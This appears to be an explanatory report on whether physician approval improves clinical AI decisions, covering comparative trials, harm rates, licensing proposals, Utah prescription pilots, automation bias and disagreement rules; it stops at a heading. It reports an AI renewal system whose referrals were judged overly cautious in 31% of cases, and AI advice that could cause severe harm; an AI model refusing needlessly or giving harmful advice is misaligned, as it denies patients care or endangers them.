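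## Physician alone, physician with AI, or AI alone?

Professional bodies tend to treat a physician's approval as the main safeguard on clinical AI. The American College of Physicians, for example, wants AI kept to a supportive role. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that this safeguard will soon make care worse.

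### The case for AI working alone

In the opening of their essay, reproduced in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and his co-authors list five tasks at which language models already match or beat physicians: getting relevant information from the patient, working out the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, it also does better than a physician and AI together, because physicians who try to correct it make things worse on balance. They expect AI to be ready to work alone on some such tasks, maybe many, by 2030.

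Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes studies in which AI outperformed physicians. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human physicians. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians who worked on 302 of those cases did so 15.9% of the time. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system found the diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case.

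The Microsoft comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage by making them work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The treatment task on the list covers only how to follow guidelines, not when to depart from them.

Two of the authors could profit if regulators accept their conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings. It also notes that the essay is an opinion column, although *JAMA*'s press release called it a peer-reviewed study. These interests are a good reason to check the evidence, but do not make the argument wrong.

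### When an override helps

The claim about physicians making things worse rests on arithmetic. Suppose an AI system is right in a share *a* of cases. A physician reviews every answer, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share *m* of the right ones. The review changes the share of right answers by

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *m*.

Take a physician who corrects half of the AI's errors and overturns only 5% of its right answers.

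| AI alone | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Right answers overturned per 100 cases | AI with physician review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 86% |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 4.75 | 92.75% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 4.95 | 94.55% |

The physician is equally skilled in every row, but a better AI system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn by mistake. When the AI is right 80% of the time, the physician's review helps as long as it overturns fewer than one in eight of the AI's right answers. At 99%, the limit is about one in 200. Emanuel made the same point to Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, with the example of an AI system that is right 99.9% of the time. For that system, the limit would be about one in 2,000.

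The formula does not include the physician's accuracy when working alone. A physician who is worse than the AI overall can still improve its results by stepping in only where the AI is weak, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. Emanuel's conclusion follows only if physicians keep overturning 5% of the AI's right answers as the software improves, but they could adjust and overturn fewer.

The formula also weights all mistakes equally. In the 95% row, the review adds about two more errors per 100 cases than it removes. It would still be worthwhile if the errors it removed were, on average, more than about twice as harmful as those it added. A physician who occasionally stops a lethal prescription but also delays some harmless ones may help patients overall while lowering the score.

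### Experiments that compared all three

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomised 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 and their normal reference sources or those sources alone. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients, and blinded graders scored their reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times.

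A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases with open-ended questions about what to do next. A third experiment, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (Daniel McDuff and colleagues, 2025), had 20 physicians work on 302 published case reports with or without an early version of AMIE. Its score is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis appeared among ten suggestions.

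| Task | AI system | Physician with usual resources | Physician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management decisions, five cases | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| List of possible diagnoses, 302 cases | AMIE | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

AI alone scored highest each time, but its lead over physicians using AI varied. In diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians who used it, and using it barely improved their scores. In management, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

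The diagnostic trial was too small to settle whether GPT-4 helped physicians. The confidence interval for its benefit ran from −4 to 8 percentage points. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* observes that this excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. It also notes that nobody tested the proposed explanations for the lack of a clear benefit, such as poor prompting or physicians dismissing correct suggestions. Prompting may well have mattered, because the researchers had refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 alone, while physicians wrote their own.

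None of these trials tested physician approval of AI decisions, which is the step a hospital would be thinking of removing. Physicians in the two GPT-4 trials could consult a chatbot as they liked, but they did not review a finished AI decision and choose whether to approve it. The trials therefore did not measure how many of the AI's errors physicians would have corrected or how many of its right answers they would have overturned.

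Newer models have replaced every general model in these studies, including o3, and scores can rise quickly. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview scored above 80% on the management cases, about twice as high as GPT-4. The near tie between physicians with AI and AI alone is therefore weak evidence about current models. Better models do not remove the other limitation, which is that the cases were summaries written after somebody had examined the patient and decided which facts mattered.

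### What happens when researchers pool the experiments

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The *JAMA* essay relies heavily on their results. Medical Economics reports that adding AI improved results when people were better than AI, but when AI was better, adding a person made results worse than using AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

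The pooled results support the claim by Emanuel and his co-authors as a description of what has usually happened. But in the 2025 review, physicians with AI failed to beat AI alone, which does not mean they did worse. Most of the 106 experiments were not about medicine, and their average result does not rule out a better arrangement.

Emanuel and his co-authors suggest that distrust is one cause. In about 75% of studies on the subject, people overrode an algorithm's advice even after learning that it was more accurate than they were, and highly trained experts did so most. Loss of skill is another possible cause. Emanuel and his co-authors also compare medicine with chess, where the best teams of people and computers once beat computers alone but no longer did by 2017. Chess is an easy case for their argument because the computer has complete information about the board and everyone agrees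 on what counts as winning, whereas a medical AI system often lacks facts that the physician has, and patients want different things.

### How often AI advice could cause serious harm

An AI system can score well on average and still give a few dangerous answers. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test for such answers, using 100 real requests that physicians had sent electronically to specialists. The requests kept the missing information and irrelevant details found in ordinary medical records. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. An AI system could fail by recommending a harmful action or by omitting an action that the patient needed.

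Advice from 20 recent or notable language models and four medical tools that look up sources before answering could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The tools that looked up sources did best. Specialists judged what could have happened if someone had followed the advice directly, so these figures are not rates of actual injury.

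More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A physician asked to approve a finished plan can strike out a wrong drug but may not notice a missing test. To catch omissions, the physician has to think about the case independently, which takes much of the time the software was meant to save.

Every model also performed worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the right answer. A hospital that tests software on only one tidy version of each case will therefore overestimate the software's performance.

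Wu and colleagues also randomised the conditions under which 101 generalist physicians worked on these cases. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their management plans, but physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with it and often left out its valuable suggestions.

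If the physicians had included those suggestions, the combined plans would have been better than either the physicians' or the AI's alone. This is the best evidence against the idea that a physician can only make a superior system worse, because it means the physicians contributed something the AI had missed. But the calculation adds suggestions that experts had already identified as valuable. A physician at work would have to pick them out from the rest, and the physicians in the study often did not.

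### Trials with patients, and the replies to the essay

The physician Sumant Ranji, one of the researchers behind NOHARM, objects that most of the studies in the *JAMA* essay measure steps in care, such as making a diagnosis or following a guideline. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve quality by measuring such steps, and Ranji says in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that they learned better scores do not necessarily mean better care.

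His example is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, published in *Nature Medicine*. Clinicians who had decision support from a language model documented diagnoses and treatment plans better, but treatment failure, the main outcome for patients, did not change. The trial shows why a hospital should not assume that better paperwork or better reasoning will improve patients' outcomes. It did not test AI working alone, so it is as much evidence against the usual hopes for physicians with AI as against the *JAMA* essay.

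A 2023 randomised trial in type 2 diabetes, also described in Medical Economics, provides evidence for AI acting with less supervision. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. Insulin adjustment suits software because patients measure their blood sugar often, and each reading shows whether the last dose was about right. Physicians get no such feedback on a decision about an anticoagulant after a brain bleed.

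Emanuel and his co-authors accept that few of their studies took place in real care. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment prevents such studies. He and his co-authors also acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including in diagnosing atrial fibrillation that comes and goes and in cases with unusual features. Physician review has the most to offer patients with unusual features.

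Robert Wachter, the physician and author of *A Giant Leap*, disagrees with Emanuel. According to the *JAMA* essay, he expects the best care to come from physicians aided by AI and regards care by AI alone as medicine's "economy class". Both predictions could be right for different tasks. Experiments so far support Emanuel's prediction for written cases, but they don't settle the question for patients whose condition and wishes someone still has to find out.

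The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) appeared in the same month as the essay. It gives physicians five lasting responsibilities:

- preserving trust through human connection
- exercising and promoting clinical judgement
- leading changes in medical practice
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession, including by training future physicians.

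The association's chief executive, John Whyte, conceded that Emanuel may be right about the tasks but replied that "medicine is not a collection of tasks", The Medical Republic reports. That is a fair answer to anyone who concludes that physicians will have nothing left to do. But a hospital decides about one task at a time, and the list does not specify which tasks need a physician's approval. Under the framework, technology could safely take on some of them. The framework also comes from an organisation that represents physicians, who have an interest in the answer. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want an emergency department to treat them with a language model. Many people would not, though their answer might depend on how its results compared with those of physicians.

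### A licence for AI

Wachter and Emanuel agree on using a licensing system to allow AI to work unsupervised. They proposed it with the health economist Alon Bergman in an article published online in *JAMA* on 29 April 2026. Bergman explains the proposal in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

An AI system would first sit the three-part examination that American physicians take, plus any relevant specialist examinations, and have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate. It would then work under supervision, much as newly qualified doctors do, with clinicians reviewing its cases. If it did well enough over a set number of patients, it would get a licence for particular tasks in a particular setting. For example, a rural clinic's system might take histories and recommend next steps but still need a clinician to prescribe.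 The licence would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the scheme, and developers' fees would pay for it.

Bergman argues mainly from the shortage of physicians. AI that helps each physician see more patients can stretch the workforce only so far, and may exhaust physicians. AI that handles a defined part of care alone adds capacity. If a clinic has lost its physicians, patients without the software may have to wait weeks or drive several hours for care.

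The examination would keep few systems out. According to Wu and colleagues, language models have already reached the top of traditional medical knowledge tests, yet many of those models still gave potentially dangerous advice on real consultations. The supervised period is more useful because it tests the software on the patients it will treat, though its value depends on what the reviewing clinicians measure. Tying the licence to a setting is also sensible. Bergman wants every hospital to check software on its own patients, and he cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system whose vendor reported good performance that did not carry over to other hospitals.

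The proposal has not become law. Axios reports that the Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion paper in August 2026 that considered assessing generative AI devices in a way similar to how physicians are assessed.

### What the Utah programmes do

Utah has gone ahead without a federal scheme. The state can agree not to enforce some of its laws against a company while the company tests a service, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. Five companies have approval for services in which AI takes over part of a clinician's work.

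| Company | What the AI does | Review before the decision takes effect | Planned later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs | Every renewal in the first phase | Samples of cases |
| Legion Health | Renews some psychiatric drugs for stable patients | First 250 renewals | The next 1,000 afterwards, then monthly samples |
| Nolla Health | Issues first-time and repeat prescriptions for acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | The next 400 weekly, then at least 10% monthly |
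| August AI | Renews drugs for long-term conditions | Every renewal at first | After the event |
| Expect Fitness | Plans pelvic floor exercises | Every plan at first | Less review, if regulators agree in writing |

These programmes are decision support as long as a physician must approve each prescription, although news coverage often describes them as AI prescribing without doctors. Doctronic's renewals still needed that approval in October 2026, about ten months after the service began (Origo, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026). In July the company had expected to automate them fully soon (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Nolla's service started on 5 October with physicians reviewing its first prescriptions in advance (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026).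 Retinal screening with IDx-DR remains a better example of autonomous clinical AI.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's programme immediately. It complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was approving every renewal in the first phase. The programme continued, but the state removed two drugs from the list.

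Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician approved in 97% of cases. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a clinician, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

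The 97% figure was calculated in a way that favours the software. A renewal that the first physician doubted could still be approved on a second review, but nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. An earlier update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also reported that outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

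Other companies must reach a set level of agreement with physicians before review is reduced. Legion needs more than 98% on its first 250 renewals and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Nolla's threshold is 95%, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla's app must also never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not get the drug or who needs a physician at once.

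Agreement is a reasonable test of whether software is about as safe as the physicians checking it, but a poor test of whether it is better. Suppose an AI system makes the right yes-or-no decision in 99% of cases and its reviewers do so in 90%. They must disagree in at least 9% of cases, so agreement cannot exceed 91%. The AI system would fail a 95% agreement threshold despite being more accurate, while software that made the same mistakes as its reviewers would pass.

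The hard-stop rule addresses the more serious danger, but 100 patients are too few to test it. If only five of them have a reason not to get the drug and the app catches all five, it could still miss almost half of such patients in the long run. Accepting that uncertainty is sensible for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but not for anticoagulants. If the 77-year-old woman had asked to renew an anticoagulant prescription written before her brain bleed, her safety would have depended on whether the software identified the bleed.

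### Evidence to require before removing approval

A hospital should first measure what its physicians' approval of AI decisions achieves. While approval is still in place, it can record each AI decision before the physician sees it, and any change the physician then makes. Independent specialists can judge the cases where the physician and the AI differ, without knowing which decision came from the AI. They should also examine a sample of cases where the two agree, because both may be wrong. The hospital can then count how many errors its physicians corrected and how many right answers they overturned, and assess how serious each was. If the changes do more harm than good, approval in its current form is not protecting patients. Before dropping it, the hospital could try limiting physicians to stopping dangerous decisions, or organising the review differently.

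The task needs firm limits, and the software has to detect when a patient falls outside them. Testing it only on ordinary patients will not check this properly because exceptions are too rare. The hospital should add test cases with known reasons to stop, including some where the decisive fact is buried in a long record or the patient mentions it only in passing. It should also change irrelevant details in the cases, as Wu and colleagues did, and check that the decision stays the same.

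Serious errors may be so rare that a short pilot misses them. If none occurs in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A pilot of 250 renewals with no serious errors is therefore compatible with a rate as high as about one in 83 renewals. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors.

For decisions that could seriously injure patients, the hospital should also want a randomised trial comparing AI decisions that take effect at once with AI decisions that wait for a physician's approval. The main measure should be patient outcomes, including harm from delays and missed treatment. Suppose 1% of patients come to serious harm when approval is required, and the hospital wants to be reasonably sure that removing it would not raise the figure above 1.5%. The trial would need about 6,200 patients in each group. A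 single hospital could reach that number for prescription renewals. For rarer decisions, several hospitals would have to work together or keep the approval.

AI has to be compared with the care that patients would otherwise receive. In a clinic without physicians, the alternative may be a long wait, so the clinic would need evidence that the software is safer than waiting. It would also need somewhere to send patients the software cannot handle.

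The hospital should repeat the tests after any substantial update to the model and keep reviewing a random sample of decisions. It should decide in advance what error rate would make it require approval again. It also needs enough physicians who can still do the task, since Emanuel himself warns that a power cut or cyberattack could make the software unavailable.

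## Organising the joint decision and handling disagreement

A hospital that still requires a physician to approve the AI's answer must decide whether the physician forms a view before seeing that answer, what the software shows, what happens when the physician and the AI disagree, what to tell the patient about it and what to put in the record. These choices affect whether the physician catches the software's errors or repeats them.

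### Who forms a view first

The order matters because of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

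Few hospitals would keep software that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the experiment does not show how many patients automation bias harms in practice. Rarer errors would mislead readers less often, though readers might also be less alert to them.

Training in AI does not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians, all trained in AI. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% among those given error-free recommendations from a language model and 73.3% among those given flawed ones. Physicians also follow bad advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless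 of the label.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics. Researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but a classifier could barely tell those notes from the notes of physicians who had worked without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

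*AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) recommends that physicians decide before consulting AI. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared that order with using AI throughout. They tested their system, PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult case reports of hormone disorders. PULSE alone gave the correct main diagnosis in 57.3% of cases, compared with 65.9% for a senior specialist, 34.6% on average for junior specialists and 23.4% for residents, who are still in training.

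Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then saw PULSE's output and could change their answers. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

| | Judged first | Used AI throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Junior specialists' accuracy | 47.6–56.1% | 45.1–59.8% |
| Residents' accuracy | Not tested | 48.8–62.2% |
| Correlation between junior specialists' answers and the AI's | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.60 |
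| Cases in which only the physician or only the AI was right | 6.1–14.6% | 12.2–36.6% |

The five physicians who judged first corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the output. They also changed some correct diagnoses to wrong ones, but each made more corrections than new errors. Accuracy was similar in the two arrangements.

Surprisingly, the physicians who judged first ended up closer to the AI. Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians who had the output from the start treated it as one more source of information and kept their independence. But that independence also led to mistakes. These physicians were right when PULSE was wrong in 3.7% to 17.1% of cases, and wrong when PULSE was right in 7.3% to 24.4%.

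The experiment is too small to settle which order is better. It had only 11 participants, and different people tried each order. Those who judged first also looked at every case a second time, which may have helped them regardless of the AI. None of the five did better than PULSE alone.

The case for having physicians judge first therefore rests less on accuracy than on keeping their judgement independent and in practice. A physician's first answer records what they thought before the software could influence them, so agreement between the two counts as evidence. But a resident who has never seen a rare disease may gain more from seeing the AI's suggestions early, because they may not have a useful first answer to give.

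In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, experienced clinicians who check moles for melanoma described turning to AI only when they were still unsure after their own examination. This saves time, but a physician who is confident and wrong will not consult the AI, so it cannot correct the mistake.

### What the software shows

A recommendation affects physicians differently depending on whether they already have a plan. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians with a plan mostly used matching AI information as reassurance. Less often, a physician without a plan simply adopted the one the software recommended.

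Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, object that most "decision support" gives physicians a finished conclusion that competes with their own. They want software to help with the reasoning instead, for example by showing how a patient is changing. Two patients with sepsis may have identical readings at noon even though one is recovering and the other is getting worse. Software that uses only the noon readings will give both the same prediction.

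The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, so an explanation should help most when it points to something the physician can check, such as the place on the scan where the software found a bleed.

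General warnings that AI makes mistakes are unlikely to be enough, given how the physicians with AI training performed. A warning about the individual patient should be more useful. For the 77-year-old woman with the brain bleed, the software could display a warning that its training data included few people with her history, which would give the physician a specific reason to doubt the estimate.

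Making people think before they accept an AI's answer looks more promising. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this approach, called "cognitive forcing", reduced over-reliance on AI. One form of it is asking physicians for their own decision first.

### How likely is a bleed when physician and AI disagree?

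Pozzi and colleagues begin with a CT scan that the physician considers normal and the AI flags as abnormal. How worried the patient should be depends on how accurate each is, how common the condition is and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

In an invented set of 1,000 head scans, 20 show a bleed. The AI and the physician each detect 90% of bleeds and clear 95% of normal scans. The AI flags 18 of the 20 bleeds, but also 49 of the 980 normal scans, so only 18 of the 67 flagged scans (27%) show a bleed.

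Suppose the physician then reads the scan and sees no bleed. If the physician's errors are independent of the AI's, the physician misses 10% of the 18 flagged bleeds, which is 1.8, and clears 95% of the 49 false alarms, which is 46.6. The chance of a bleed is now

1.8 / (1.8 + 46.6) ≈ 4%.

The same calculation gives all four possible results.

| Who sees a bleed | Scans with a bleed | Normal scans | Chance of a bleed |
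|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Only the AI | 1.8 | 46.6 | 4% |
| Only the physician | 1.8 | 46.6 | 4% |
| Neither | 0.2 | 884.5 | 0.02% |

A 4% chance of a brain bleed is about twice the 2% risk before anyone read the scan. It may well justify a second look, since a missed bleed can kill.

The risk is much higher if the physician misses half of the bleeds that the AI flags. Nine of the 18 flagged bleeds are then among the scans the physician clears, and the chance of a bleed in one of those scans is 9 / (9 + 46.6), or about 16%. This physician detects at most 11 of the 20 bleeds, or 55%, and so cannot be the physician who detects 90%. But a hospital could easily confuse the two, because a physician who finds 90% of bleeds in general may find only half of the very small ones. If the AI has flagged a very small bleed, the 4% figure is falsely reassuring.

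Shared mistakes also make agreement less reassuring. If the physician misses the same two bleeds as the AI, a scan both have cleared has about a 1 in 440 chance of showing a bleed, compared with 1 in 4,400 if their errors are independent.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose that if the AI's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, the physician must ask another physician for a second opinion. If the AI and the first physician agree, no further step is required.

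Kempt and Nagel argue that when two physicians disagree, each should become less confident, because they are roughly equal experts looking at the same evidence. They can then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see that they need more tests. Kempt and Nagel think AI cannot take part in this exchange, because its output comes from statistical patterns rather than reasons it could defend or revise. The physician can neither argue with the software nor ignore it, and still has to answer for the diagnosis. A second physician can discuss the case and share responsibility for the result.

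Language models weaken one step of this argument, since they can now state reasons and respond to objections. Those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a physician can still check them against the patient's record. Even without that step, there is a good practical case for the rule. In the scan example, physician and AI disagree on about 97 scans in 1,000. If those cases go to a second physician who is equally accurate and whose errors are also independent, the hospital finds 19.4 of the 20 bleeds, compared with 18 for one physician alone. False alarms fall from 49 to about 7.

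Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as well. Physician and AI may reach the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule would have to apply to agreement too, which would use up the time that AI was supposed to save. When AI agrees with a physician who is wrong, Rosenbacke and colleagues call it false confirmation, and their simulations suggest that it would be common.

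The objection is more serious the more often the two make the same mistakes. Checking the roughly 900 scans on which they agree would take more than nine times as many second readings as the rule requires. That effort would be hard to defend if their errors are independent, because those scans would then contain only 0.2 missed bleeds. If the errors are shared, the number rises to two, a tenth of all the bleeds. A hospital can find out which case is closer to the truth by checking a random sample of those scans.

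The rule also works only if the physician judges first. On a *BMJ* blog, Kempt and Nagel themselves worry that physicians will look at the AI's diagnosis and fit their own to it, so that no disagreement appears. Software can prevent this by withholding its diagnosis until the physician has entered one.

Pozzi and colleagues have a different objection, which is that many disagreements about treatment have no single right answer for a second physician to find. In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lungs, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. The AI system recommends a full dose of an anticoagulant, while the physician would rather monitor the patient without drugs. Consulting a colleague could delay treatment, and the colleague might suggest yet another option.

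They argue that the physician should first ask what the disagreement is about. The AI may have only the scan, while the physician can see that the patient is stable. The AI and the physician may instead have the same facts but weigh the risks differently or serve different goals. The physician could repeat a test, change the dose or refer the patient to a specialist. In the example, the physician might settle on a short course of the drug.

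The questions are useful, but a compromise is not necessarily safer than either original plan. A short course still exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding and may protect less well against another clot, so it needs its own evidence. Pozzi and colleagues also reject any standard procedure for all disagreements, but staff on a night shift need one, even if it allows exceptions.

A reasonable procedure would start by checking whether the physician knows something the software does not. If so, someone should enter it and run the software again. If the disagreement turns on what matters most to the patient, the physician should ask the patient. If there is time, a second physician can help with the disagreements that remain. In an emergency, the physician may have to choose the option that is easier to reverse.

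Many physicians favour something like the rule. In the survey *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, 53% said they would ask for a third opinion if an equally accurate AI system disagreed with a physician. If the AI were more accurate, 68% would ask for one and 11% would side with the AI. Kempt and Nagel accept that the need for care outweighs the rule when no physician is available.

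### Conditions for a physician to disagree

Physicians can correct software only if their working conditions allow it. Funer and Wiesing (2024) name three such conditions in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*. They argue that physicians have discretion only because it helps patients, and that it would be right to limit that discretion if something else helped patients more.

The physician needs a reliable evaluation of the software and enough detail to judge whether its recommendation suits this patient. That detail should include any gaps in the training data that could affect the patient, but the physician does not need to understand every calculation.

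The physician must be able to combine the AI's output with guidelines, experience and the patient's wishes, and then explain the result. Funer and Wiesing draw on a list of skills by Sand and colleagues, which includes knowing the software's error rates, understanding how poor input affects its output, and noticing when its performance changes over time.

Physicians may have no real choice about following the software even if their hospital never orders them to. Staff shortages can leave them too little time to review a recommendation, and payment schemes can penalise the extra work. Fear of legal consequences can lead them to treat the software's advice almost as a command. Agreeing with the software is also usually easier, because a physician who disagrees has to produce more evidence.

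van Voorst (2025), in *Redefining intelligence*, describes what happens when these conditions are missing. Fieldwork in four hospitals included staff who were formally responsible for overseeing an AI system and knew it. But they trusted the system naively and did not understand how it worked, so they had little critical influence on the results. The same study quotes a cardiologist whose software marked in red the patients to call that morning. She treated the list as a suggestion and did not necessarily call them.

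A hospital can test all three conditions together by putting known errors into practice cases. If physicians miss the errors in the time they normally have but catch them when given longer, the problem is the workload. If they miss the errors even with more time, they need better information or more training.

### What to tell the patient

Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025), in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, think patients usually need not be told about AI decision support, just as they need not be told about other hospital software. Their legal analysis is Swiss, though they expect the conclusions to apply broadly in Europe. They want explicit consent when the software in effect makes the decision, or when the physician cannot check it.

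One of their examples is software that predicts future atrial fibrillation from a heart tracing with a normal rhythm. The physician has never seen the irregular rhythm and cannot verify the prediction, yet the patient may take an anticoagulant for life because of it. Patients should also know if a chatbot is taking their history. They may have a legal right to know that their data will leave the hospital, and they should be told about the AI if it favours a much riskier treatment than their physician does.

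In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 85.1% of 201 physicians agreed that patients must always be informed when AI is used in diagnosis or treatment, and 82.1% wanted consent forms to mention AI recommendations. Disclosure seems unlikely to damage trust much, because participants in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally said that their physician's use of AI would not change their opinion of the physician.

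Shaw and colleagues are right that announcing every drug-interaction check would waste time. But their distinction blurs when a physician almost always accepts the software's advice, because the software then has more influence than its official role suggests. A better test is whether the AI's output changed the recommendation or conflicts with it. If so, the patient has a reason to hear about it.

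Physicians who tell a patient that they disagree with the AI should not leave the patient to resolve the disagreement. Funer and Wiesing describe physicians who cannot resolve a conflict and feel they can only present both recommendations and let the patient choose. Patients can help to interpret AI output, but they still need their physician's view. The woman's physician might explain that the software recommends an anticoagulant but did not take account of the old blood on the surface of her brain, so the physician advises against the drug. She can then question that reason instead of guessing which recommendation to trust. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, 66.8% of 229 patients would follow the physician's diagnosis in a disagreement and only 2.6% would follow the AI's, so without an explanation most would probably side with the physician.

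### What to record

A record of the final decision alone cannot show whether the software helped. The hospital also needs:

- the physician's view before the AI's answer appeared, and how confident the physician was
- the AI's answer, the version of the software and the facts it had about the patient
- the final decision and the main reason for it
- any second opinion
- what the physician told the patient about the AI.

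With these entries, a hospital can calculate how often physicians correct their own mistakes after seeing the AI's answer and how often they abandon a correct answer because of it, the two rates that Huang and colleagues measured. If a physician almost never changes anything, the entries also show whether they had reached the same answers independently.

The form can encourage automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking AI suggestions in an annotation task were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If a physician can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the form favours acceptance. Asking for one short reason in either case removes the difference in effort and meets Jongsma and Sand's demand that physicians justify agreement.

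### Keeping skills in use

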